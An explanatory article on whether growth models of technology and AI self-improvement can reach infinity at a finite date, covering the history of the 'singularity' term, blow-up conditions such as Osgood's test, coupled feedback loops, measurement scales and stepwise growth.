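# Mathematical singularity and technological singularity: can evolving systems reach a point where their variables become infinite?

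## What do "mathematical singularity" and "technological singularity" mean?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or stops being defined. The technological singularity is a forecast period in which machine intelligence drives change faster or further than people can foresee. Its name comes from the mathematical term, and some readers have concluded that the forecast must predict something infinite, such as infinite intelligence, infinite knowledge, or infinitely fast progress at a particular date. Whether any evolving system can reach such a point is a question about equations and the systems they describe, and it is separate from whether the forecast depends on a system doing so.

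### Singularities in mathematics

The standard example of a mathematical singularity is the function 1/x at x = 0. At x = 0.1 its value is 10, at x = 0.001 it is 1,000, and it exceeds any given number once x is positive and close enough to zero. At zero the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians also use the word "singularity" for points where a function stays finite nearby but is irregular in some other way. The absolute value of x has a singularity at zero because its graph has a sharp corner there and so no definite slope, although its value is 0. The function sin(1/x) has one at zero because it swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster as x nears zero and never settles on a value.

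None of them involves time. A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when the input is time and the quantity grows without bound as time approaches a finite date, called the singular date and often written t*. A process that followed such a rule exactly would reach the singularity simply by continuing.

Doubling times show how this differs from ordinary fast growth. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The first keeps doubling every ten years, while each doubling of the second takes half as long as the one before.

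| Size of the quantity | Year reached if every doubling takes 10 years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| about 1 million | 200 | 19.99998 |
| infinity | never | 20 |

The quantity with the fixed doubling time grows exponentially, meaning at a constant percentage rate. It will eventually pass any number, but it is finite at every date. The other quantity takes 10 years to double, then 5 years, then 2.5 years and so on. These times add up to 20 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 20. It passes a million about ten minutes before the 20 years are up.

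In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes how to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth by plotting 1 divided by the quantity. For the accelerating quantity in the table, this inverse falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to one half at year 10, one quarter at year 15 and zero at year 20, so the growth is hyperbolic. The inverse of an exponentially growing quantity also shrinks but never reaches zero.

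Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singular date, however. Suppose the waits are 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on. They also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Such growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, and super-exponential growth may or may not have a singular date. Accelerating progress, even with each doubling coming sooner than the last, is therefore not yet evidence of a blow-up, because whether one occurs depends on how fast the waits shrink.

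### How the word moved into technology

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in the technological sense is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary for his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

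In the theory of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Taken literally, the phrase would therefore describe wild behaviour rather than growth to infinity. But Ulam gives no function or variable to which the technical meaning could apply, and he also used other mathematical terms loosely. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where a formula first defines it. The singularity remark directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and that people might come to value abstract science less. It concerns a break in the human way of life and does not mention intelligent machines.

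In his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

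The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Writers on AI now call this process recursive self-improvement.

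Nothing in Good's argument is infinite yet. It includes no minimum size for each improvement, and improvements can continue forever without exceeding a finite limit. If scores rise from 100 to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the one before, they never pass 200. The argument also includes no timetable. If every generation of machines took a year to design the next, infinitely many generations would take forever, however large the gains. To get a singular date, one would have to add assumptions about both the size and the timing of the improvements, which Good did not try to do. The section headings of his article are mostly about meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells, and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on.

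Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a later interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He put it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls this piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in it that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

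Vinge's metaphor comes from physics, where the equations for a black hole contain infinite quantities at the centre. He borrowed the black hole's impenetrability rather than the infinities. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge had in mind a practical version of this problem, in which a novelist who wanted to set a comprehensible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

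Vinge's longer essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, made the term widely known. In it he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress.

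Two phrases in Vinge's essay sound mathematical. One is "exponential runaway", which, taken strictly, rules out a singular date because an exponential is finite at every date. The other is the suggestion that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This resembles the shrinking waits in the table, but Vinge gives no rule for how much shorter each interval would be, so we can't tell whether the intervals add up to a finite time. Anders Sandberg also notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the essay contains no quantitative model, and that whether its feedback would produce a finite-time singularity or merely accelerating growth depends on the exact form of the equation.

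Some of Vinge's readers added the idea of infinity to his argument. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen starts from a doubling period of about 15 years for scientific discovery and notes that the period is getting shorter. He says Vinge would argue that it will soon reach zero, at which point an infinite amount of knowledge would appear in a finite time. Vinge's 1993 essay has no such calculation. Heylighen also warns that models like this are metaphors, and says he expects a fundamental transition, not an actual infinity.

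### Where an infinite quantity does appear

At least one early model does diverge. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) considered what happens once machines can do the work of computer scientists. In Sandberg's account of the model, money buys computing power, computing power adds to the effective number of researchers, and the doubling time of computing power per dollar is inversely proportional to that number. The research community then becomes infinite at a finite date. In Sandberg's worked example, computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and the singularity occurs about 11 years after machines reach near-human ability. Cutting the spending to a tenth only delays it to about 21 years after that point.

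A simpler version of the argument became better known. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, two years of work takes them one calendar year after the first doubling, six months after the next, and so on. The waits shrink as in the accelerating column of the table, but the first is two years instead of ten, so the singular date comes after four years. Chalmers also assumes that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level within the four years.

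Neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky believed it would happen. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics prevent endless doubling, though he thinks they still leave room for machines far beyond human capacity. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1998) called his passage an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and said that continuing the doubling time endlessly "is not justified".

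### Nine meanings of one word

By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature, "the singularity" had collected so many meanings that he sorted them into a list:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
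- **Intelligence explosion:** Good's feedback loop, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** smarter-than-human intelligence comes into existence, at whatever pace.
- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Sandberg files Vinge here, while noting that his essay uses several meanings.
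- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial intelligences succeed humanity.
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings larger payoffs but also more instability, until a crisis forces a change in the dynamics.
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
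- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time.

Only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, consider it plausible. He offers one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches an infinite amount of information at its end. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite idea, since growth on an S-shaped curve has a ceiling.

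Equations with a singular date also appear under other headings, such as a model of city growth that Sandberg classes under complexity disaster. Its authors do not think a city could reach the singularity. They read the approaching date as a warning that resources will run short and growth will reverse unless some innovation resets the process. Other meanings need no acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine ability rises at a steady rate from far below the human level. Observers barely notice the rise until machine ability crosses the fairly narrow range of human ability and superintelligence emerges.

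Chalmers uses a coarser division. In the loose sense, "singularity" means ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it means a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He takes the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesised event as a "discontinuity in human history" beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how it interacts with artificial agents. A mathematical discontinuity does not require infinity either, because a function can jump from 1 to 5 and remain finite everywhere.

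Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" led people to assume that the technological kind must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That objection applies to infinite progress but not to the other meanings on his list. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast about machines as mathematically certain because a curve goes to infinity on paper.

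Avoiding both mistakes means keeping three questions apart:

1. **Does the equation diverge?** This is pure mathematics. For Solomonoff's model the answer is yes.
2. **Does the equation describe the real system all the way to the singular date?** This takes evidence about the system. Solomonoff's model would need computing power per dollar to go on doubling, in ever shorter times, without end.
3. **Does the forecast need either of these to be true?** Solomonoff also expected that machines able to do research would speed up research. That could be right even if the doublings stop after the tenth.

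## Which growth equations reach infinity at a finite date?

In most growth models, the speed at which a quantity grows depends on its present size. If x is the quantity, the equation has the form dx/dt = f(x), where dx/dt is the speed of growth and the function f gives that speed for each value of x. This is a feedback loop, since growth changes x, which changes how fast x grows. Whether x reaches infinity at a finite date depends on f.

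### Power laws

The usual choice for f is a power of x:

dx/dt = k·x^r

The constant k scales the speed of growth, and the exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on x. With r = 0, the speed is constant. Doubling x doubles the speed when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2.

To solve the equation for a quantity that starts at x0, divide both sides by x^r and integrate from time 0 to time t. For any r other than 1, this gives

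x^(1−r) = x0^(1−r) + (1−r)·k·t

If r is below 1, then 1−r is positive and the right-hand side increases linearly with time, so x grows forever but is finite at every date. It grows roughly as the square of time when r = 1/2 and as the tenth power of time when r = 0.9, and exponential growth eventually overtakes both.

If r equals 1, integration instead gives ln x = ln x0 + k·t, or x = x0·e^(kt), which is exponential growth.

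If r is above 1, then 1−r is negative, and it is easier to write the solution with the powers in the denominator:

1/x^(r−1) = 1/x0^(r−1) − (r−1)·k·t

Now the right-hand side falls in a straight line, so it must reach zero. The left-hand side can only fall to zero if x grows past every finite value. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for t gives the singular date:

t* = x0^(1−r) / (k·(r−1))

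Suppose x starts at 1, k is 0.05 per year and r is 2. The solution is 1/x = 1 − t/20, so x is 2 at year 10, 4 at year 15, 20 at year 19 and infinite at year 20. This is the accelerating quantity from the earlier table of doubling times. The solution ends at year 20, because after that the formula gives negative values, and a size can't be negative.

In the next table, the starting value and k stay the same and only r changes. All five quantities initially grow at 5 per cent a year.

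| r | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 100 | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 6 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 12 | none |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 148 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.87 | 1,024 | year 200 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 20 | infinite | no value | year 20 |

The singular date is very sensitive to r. Lowering r from 2 to 1.1 moves the date from year 20 to year 200, and r = 1.01 would move it to year 2000. At r = 1, growth is exponential and there is no singular date. Yet after 20 years the quantity with r = 1.1 is only about 6 per cent larger than the exponential one, so fairly small errors in the data could hide whether growth will ever become infinite. When Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted such curves to long historical series in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, many different solutions matched the data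 almost equally well.

The date also depends on the starting value. With r = 2, starting at 2 instead of 1 moves it from year 20 to year 10. Mathematicians call such a singularity "movable" because the equation alone does not determine its date.

### The blow-up condition

Other rules for f need a more general test. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, derives one by adding up travel times. When x grows at speed f(x), it takes a time of dx/f(x) to climb a small distance dx. The time for the whole climb from x0 to infinity is therefore

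t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 to infinity

The variable x becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if this integral is finite, and the value of the integral is that date. The function f must also be positive at every level from x0 upwards, because x stops growing at any level where f falls to zero. For f(x) = k·x^r, the integral is finite only when r is above 1, and its value is then given by the formula for t* above.

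Mathematicians call this Osgood's test, after W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) starts from the test to study equations with random disturbances.

*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) extends Osgood's test to growth whose coefficient changes over time, so that dx/dt = a(t)·f(x). The integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value of x to infinity gives the amount that a(t) must accumulate for x to become infinite. This happens at a finite date only if the integral of a(t) over all future time exceeds that amount.

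A modest difference in how quickly k decays can determine whether x becomes infinite. In the worked case, suppose that k starts at 0.05 and decays by about 4 per cent a year. The total push is 1.25, and x needs only 1 to become infinite, so it still does, but at about year 40 instead of year 20. If k decays by about 6 per cent a year, the total push is only 0.83 and x levels off at 6.

Outside influences can also make a variable infinite at a finite date. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues give an example in which the coefficient fades too fast for x to diverge by itself. When they add a steadily growing contribution from outside, x becomes infinite in finite time.

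Random shocks can have the opposite effect. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, simulated the r = 2 equation with random shocks that scale with size in the same way growth does. Runs with the same settings exploded at very different times, including about periods 26, 85 and 180. With a smaller k and larger shocks, simulated growth did not explode within 200 periods, while the equation without shocks diverges at period 100.

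### Faster than any exponential, with no singular date

Among power laws, everything faster than exponential has a singular date. This is a peculiarity of power laws. The standard counterexample is

dx/dt = x·ln x

Its growth rate, which is the speed of growth divided by x, equals ln x. That rises without limit as x grows, so x eventually overtakes every exponential. To find the solution, let u = ln x. Then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially, and x itself grows as the exponential of an exponential:

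x = x0^(e^t)

This is double-exponential growth. It requires a starting value above 1, because ln 1 is zero and a quantity that starts at 1 stays there.

With k = 0.05 per year in front of the rule and a starting value of x = e (about 2.718), growth again begins at 5 per cent a year. By year 20, x is about 15. By year 100 it has 65 digits, and by year 200 it has more than 9,500, but it remains finite at every date. Its doubling times shrink roughly like the earlier series of 10, 10/2 and 10/3 years.

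Multiplying the rule by one more factor, ln(ln x), gives triple-exponential growth. Further nested logarithms can be added in the same way indefinitely, and x won't reach infinity at a finite date unless the last factor is raised to a power above 1. Kendiukhov points out that no single boundary function separates rules that diverge at a finite date from those that don't. The table below lists a selection from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with r = 1.1 added and constants left out.

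| Speed of growth f(x) | How x grows with time | Singular date? |
|---|---|---|
| √x | t² | no |
| x | e^t | no |
| x·ln x | e^(e^t) | no |
| x·(ln x)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| x^1.1 | 1/(t* − t)^10 | yes |
| x² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^x | −ln(t* − t) | yes |

The last row shows that a variable need not be enormous just before its singular date. If dx/dt = e^x and x = 0 at t = 0, the singular date is t = 1. One millionth of a unit before that date, x is only about 14.

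Economists sometimes call exponential growth a knife-edge, since r would have to be exactly 1. By that reasoning, the zone around x·ln x, between exponential growth and growth with a singular date, looks narrower still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that this assumes a power law, whereas the two factors in x·ln x could come from different sources. For instance, if x is a number of researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of x because they learn a little from one another, their combined output follows x·ln x. The essay accepts that the zone is narrow and that a little duplicated work could push growth out of it. The zone is much wider if improvements come in separate steps instead of feeding back continuously.

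### Why a measured stretch of growth cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition adds up the time a variable takes to grow through successive ranges of values, up to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Whether there is a singular date therefore depends on how the variable grows above the measured range.

A quantity that follows the r = 2 rule with k = 0.05 until it reaches 1,000, and then grows in direct proportion to its size, never becomes infinite. It reaches 1,000 at year 19.98, about a week before the original equation diverges, and from then on doubles every five days. A second quantity grows at a steady 5 per cent a year until it reaches 1,000, which takes 138 years, and then switches to a rule with r = 2. If its growth rate is still 5 per cent at the switch, it becomes infinite 20 years later. Observers with data only up to 1,000 would wrongly expect a singular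 date for the first quantity and none for the second.

Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose that a quantity grows at a rate of 10 per cent a month, then 20 per cent, then 30 per cent, and that the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calculates that x = e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After a year x is about 1,300 times its starting value, and after two years about 3 trillion times, but there is no singular date. This growth is even slower than the double exponential. A modeller who assumed a power law would wrongly conclude from the rising rates that r is above 1 and that a singular date is coming. The first three readings alone can't rule out a singular date either, since growth could respond more strongly to size later on.

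Economists often summarise such measurements as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. For dx/dt = k·x^r, the elasticity of growth speed with respect to size is r at every size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call growth a self-sustaining acceleration when this elasticity exceeds 1 with all outside inputs held fixed. They stress that it may not last, because elasticities can change.

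Even an elasticity that always exceeds 1 does not guarantee a singular date. For x·ln x, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln x, which is always above 1 but falls towards it as x grows. When x is about 22,000, the elasticity is 1.1, the same as for a power law with r = 1.1. Even a perfect measurement of the elasticity at that point would not distinguish the two rules, although only the power law has a singular date. A singular date is guaranteed if the elasticity stays above some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.05, however large x becomes, but no finite set of data can establish that it does.

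Cunningham and colleagues describe one way an elasticity can fall. Suppose a computation has two necessary steps and feedback improves only one of them. While that step accounts for much of the total cost, each improvement to it reduces the total noticeably. Once its cost is close to zero, the other step makes up almost all of the total, so further improvements hardly reduce it and the growth spurt ends.

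In Kendiukhov's simulations, moderate random shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. A measured elasticity above 1 is still some evidence that a variable will become infinite at a finite date, but the strength of that evidence depends on what is known about the process at levels nobody has observed.

### Quantities that feed each other's growth

Many growth models contain several quantities, and these can diverge together when none would diverge alone. Suppose that x and y both start at 1 and follow

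dx/dt = 0.05·x·y and dy/dt = 0.05·x·y

The quantities x and y start equal and grow at the same speed, so they stay equal. Each therefore follows dx/dt = 0.05·x² and becomes infinite at year 20. If either stayed at 1, the other would grow exponentially at 5 per cent a year. Kendiukhov uses a pair of equations of this form for economic output and the level of artificial intelligence.

Neither quantity even has to contribute to its own growth. Take

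dx/dt = y^a and dy/dt = x^b

With y fixed, x grows only linearly, and vice versa. If a and b are both 1, the pair grows exponentially. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating shows that, in the long run, y grows as x raised to the power (b+1)/(a+1). Substituting this into the first equation gives a power law for x alone, with r = a(b+1)/(a+1), and r exceeds 1 exactly when a·b exceeds 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 3, for example, x responds weakly to y, but y responds strongly enough to x that the product is 1.5 and both quantities diverge.

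Here a and b are the elasticities of the two links, and their product is the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues extend this to longer chains, in which an accumulating quantity affects its own growth through several intermediate steps. They multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. Suppose a technology's direct effect on its own progress has an elasticity of 0.4, which means strongly diminishing returns. If it also acts through an intermediate step whose two links have elasticities of 0.8 and 0.9, that path contributes 0.72. The total is 1.12, so growth accelerates even though every link has an elasticity below 1.

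When several quantities accumulate at once, the elasticities form a matrix that records how strongly each quantity affects the growth of the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for accelerating growth in such a network. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, exceeds 1. If the elasticities also stay constant, the quantities reach infinity at a finite date.

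Johansen and Sornette work through an economic example with a fixed population. Technology A grows at a speed proportional to A^θ·K^β, where K is capital. Capital grows in proportion to output, which depends on both technology and capital. If technology is fixed, capital has diminishing returns and can't diverge. Technology diverges with fixed capital only if θ is above 1. When both can grow, the condition becomes θ + β > 1. For example, if θ and β are both 0.6, technology and capital become infinite on the same date.

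A ceiling on one quantity does not necessarily prevent growth to infinity at a finite date, because another quantity can raise the ceiling. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives the example of a pair of equations from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. Population grows towards a maximum set by technology, and technology grows in proportion to both itself and population. Population would level off if technology were fixed, and technology would grow exponentially if population were fixed. Together they follow a hyperbola, because each advance in technology raises the maximum population and the larger population speeds up the next advance.

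### When the choice of measure creates the infinity

So far x has been a number with an obvious meaning, but many quantities can be measured on several scales, and the shape of their growth depends on the scale. For example, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs that improve linearly on the Elo scale therefore improve exponentially on the more basic one, and both descriptions are equally correct.

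A singular date is more robust, because taking a logarithm does not move it. If x grows past every finite number by year 20, so does ln x, though far more slowly. In the worked case, ln x is only 3 at year 19 and about 14 when x passes a million, but it still becomes infinite at year 20. The logarithm turns the rule dx/dt = 0.05·x² into an equation of the e^x type, whose values in the table stay small until just before the singular date. Labels such as "exponential" do change with the scale, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an exponential, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

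A measure with a maximum value removes the infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with reliability. A hypothetical machine fails at every task in year 0, and its success rate then rises by five percentage points a year. It succeeds half the time at year 10, three quarters of the time at year 15, 95 per cent of the time at year 19 and always from year 20. If the same machine is measured by the average number of tasks per failure, the figures for those years are 1 at the start, then 2, 4, 20 and, at year 20, infinity. They follow the same hyperbola as the worked case, but at the singular date the machine has only stopped making mistakes. The same caution applies to the "time horizon" of an AI system, the length of the tasks it can complete.

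In some equations, the quantity stays finite and only its growth rate becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette give an example whose solution starts at 1 and reaches about 2.72 at t = 0.37, where the curve becomes vertical.

Physicists use the term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the method of measurement, and "essential singularity" for one that no change of coordinates can remove. ("Essential singularity" has a different meaning in the theory of complex functions.) Longitude has a coordinate singularity at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet and longitude is undefined, although the surface there is physically ordinary. The best-known case in physics is in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which has a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary inside which not even light can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity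 was an artefact of his coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in every coordinate system.

Applying the distinction to growth takes care, because any measure x that becomes infinite can be replaced by 1 − 1/x, which only reaches 1. In the theory of black holes, physicists can check quantities that have the same value in all coordinates. Certain measures of the curvature of space and time, for example, are finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre. Growth models have no general equivalent, so the answer depends on whether the chosen measure counts something real. A population's size is a count of people, and replotting it on another scale would not make an infinite number of people possible. Intelligence, however, has no agreed unit, so an infinite score on one scale could be finite on another.

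## Can growth that comes in separate steps still diverge?

The growth equations so far assume instant feedback, so x starts growing faster as soon as it rises. Real feedback takes time. A child has to grow up before having children, and engineers have to build a faster computer before anyone can use it to design the next one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of about that length. A listener hardly notices such short steps, and a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. The difference between stepped and continuous growth matters more when each step lasts months or years.

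### Fixed steps

In the worked case, x starts at 1, follows dx/dt = 0.05·x² and becomes infinite at year 20. Suppose instead that x changes only once a year, and that each year's gain depends on the value of x at the start of that year:

x next year = x + 0.05·x²

Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a difference equation.

| Year | Continuous growth | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
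| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 20 | 7.1 |
| 20 | infinite | 9.6 |
| 25 | no value | about 2,100 |
| 27 | no value | about 2.4 billion |
| 30 | no value | a number with 66 digits |

By the late twenties, the number of digits in x roughly doubles every year. This growth is double-exponential, so x stays finite at every date. Shorter steps bring x closer to the continuous curve, but x still never becomes infinite at any date. With monthly steps, x is about 60 at year 20.

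Only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Twenty years of monthly steps, for example, add only 240 finite gains. Stronger feedback does not change this. If the yearly gain is e^x and x starts at 1, x passes 30 billion billion at the third step. Later values are too long to write out, but they are all finite. The continuous version of this rule diverges in less than five months.

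Similarly, a bank that adds interest daily pays slightly more than one that adds it yearly, because the interest starts earning interest sooner. The frequency of compounding matters far more when growth is faster than exponential. To become infinite by a finite date, a quantity must compound infinitely many times before then, which is possible in a continuous equation but not with steps of fixed length.

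### Steps that get shorter

Steps can take different amounts of time. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote the essay, uses the term "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to complete one full turn. He takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born.

His 2026 theorem concerns a quantity that grows by some finite amount at the end of each turn. It has a singular date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

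1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter and shorter parts. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, so x is finite at every date. If the gains have a finite total, x can never exceed its starting value plus that total. A singular date therefore requires generation times with a finite total and gains with an infinite total.

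Now suppose that both hold, and let t* be the sum of all the generation times. Because the gains add up to infinity, x passes any given number, such as a trillion, after a finite number of turns. Those turns finish before t*, since more turns always follow and each takes some time. So x passes every finite value before t*.

Ord gives an example that fails only the first condition. The loop's turns take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each one multiplies x by 2^x. Starting from 1, x goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. But there is no singular date, because the generation times shrink too slowly for the loop to complete infinitely many turns in a finite time. It completes about 12,000 turns in the first ten years and about 270 million in the first twenty.

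The improving machines from the discussion of Good's argument fail the second condition, because each gain is half the one before and their scores never pass 200. If the generation times are 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, the machines go through infinitely many improvements within 20 years, but their score only reaches 200.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord compares his 2^x example with a far weaker loop, in which the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to x. The generation times shrink very slightly faster than in the 2^x example, and their total is about 100.6 years. The gains shrink too, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so x becomes infinite at year 100.6. Its total gain is still only about 69 by year 50, and about 460 one year before the singular date.

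In a continuous power law, the exponent r determines whether there is a singular date, but it does not distinguish larger gains from quicker steps, because the equation has no separate generation time. When the two are modeled separately, whether growth diverges by a finite date depends almost entirely on the steps getting quicker. The gains can stay the same size at every step, or even shrink, provided that they do not shrink too fast.

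### How quickly must successive machines speed up?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells Solomonoff's 1985 model in steps, with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's version. Computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on. These times add up to four years and the gains get larger each time, so both of Ord's conditions hold and the singularity falls at the end of year 4.

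Solomonoff himself used continuous equations, and in them the research community becomes larger instead of faster. Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

These are the two links of the feedback loop described earlier: spending adds machines to the community, and the community makes computing power cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community that stayed at its original size would double x every four years. Combining the two equations eliminates x:

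dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation behaves like the r = 2 rule. The equation has a singular date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite in less than five years.

These equations contain no delays, so each dollar immediately becomes a working researcher whose discoveries immediately make the next machine cheaper. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of his main example.

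In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest link between knowledge and computer speed that would still produce a singularity at a finite date. He called the world's knowledge W and computer speed V, and assumed that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. He first supposed that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed, so that V = e^W. This model diverges, but he considered it too optimistic because a new discovery often makes an older one obsolete and the benefits do not all multiply.

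Moravec then weakened the link between V and W. The model still had a singular date when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, and even when he used V = W². With V = W, growth was only exponential. The boundary therefore lay somewhere between W and W², where he had expected growth without a singular date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec arrived at the nested logarithms, x·ln x·ln(ln x) and so on, that separate continuous rules with a singular date from those without one.

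The same boundary applies to a series of machines that each design the next. If the nth machine is n times as fast as the first, its design work takes 1/n as long. In the table below, the first machine needs two years to design its successor.

| Speed of the nth machine, compared with the first | Successive design times in years | Total time for infinitely many designs |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.50 … | infinite |
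| n^1.1 | 2, 0.93, 0.60, 0.44 … | about 21 years |
| n² | 2, 0.50, 0.22, 0.13 … | about 3.3 years |
| 2^(n−1) | 2, 1, 0.50, 0.25 … | 4 years |

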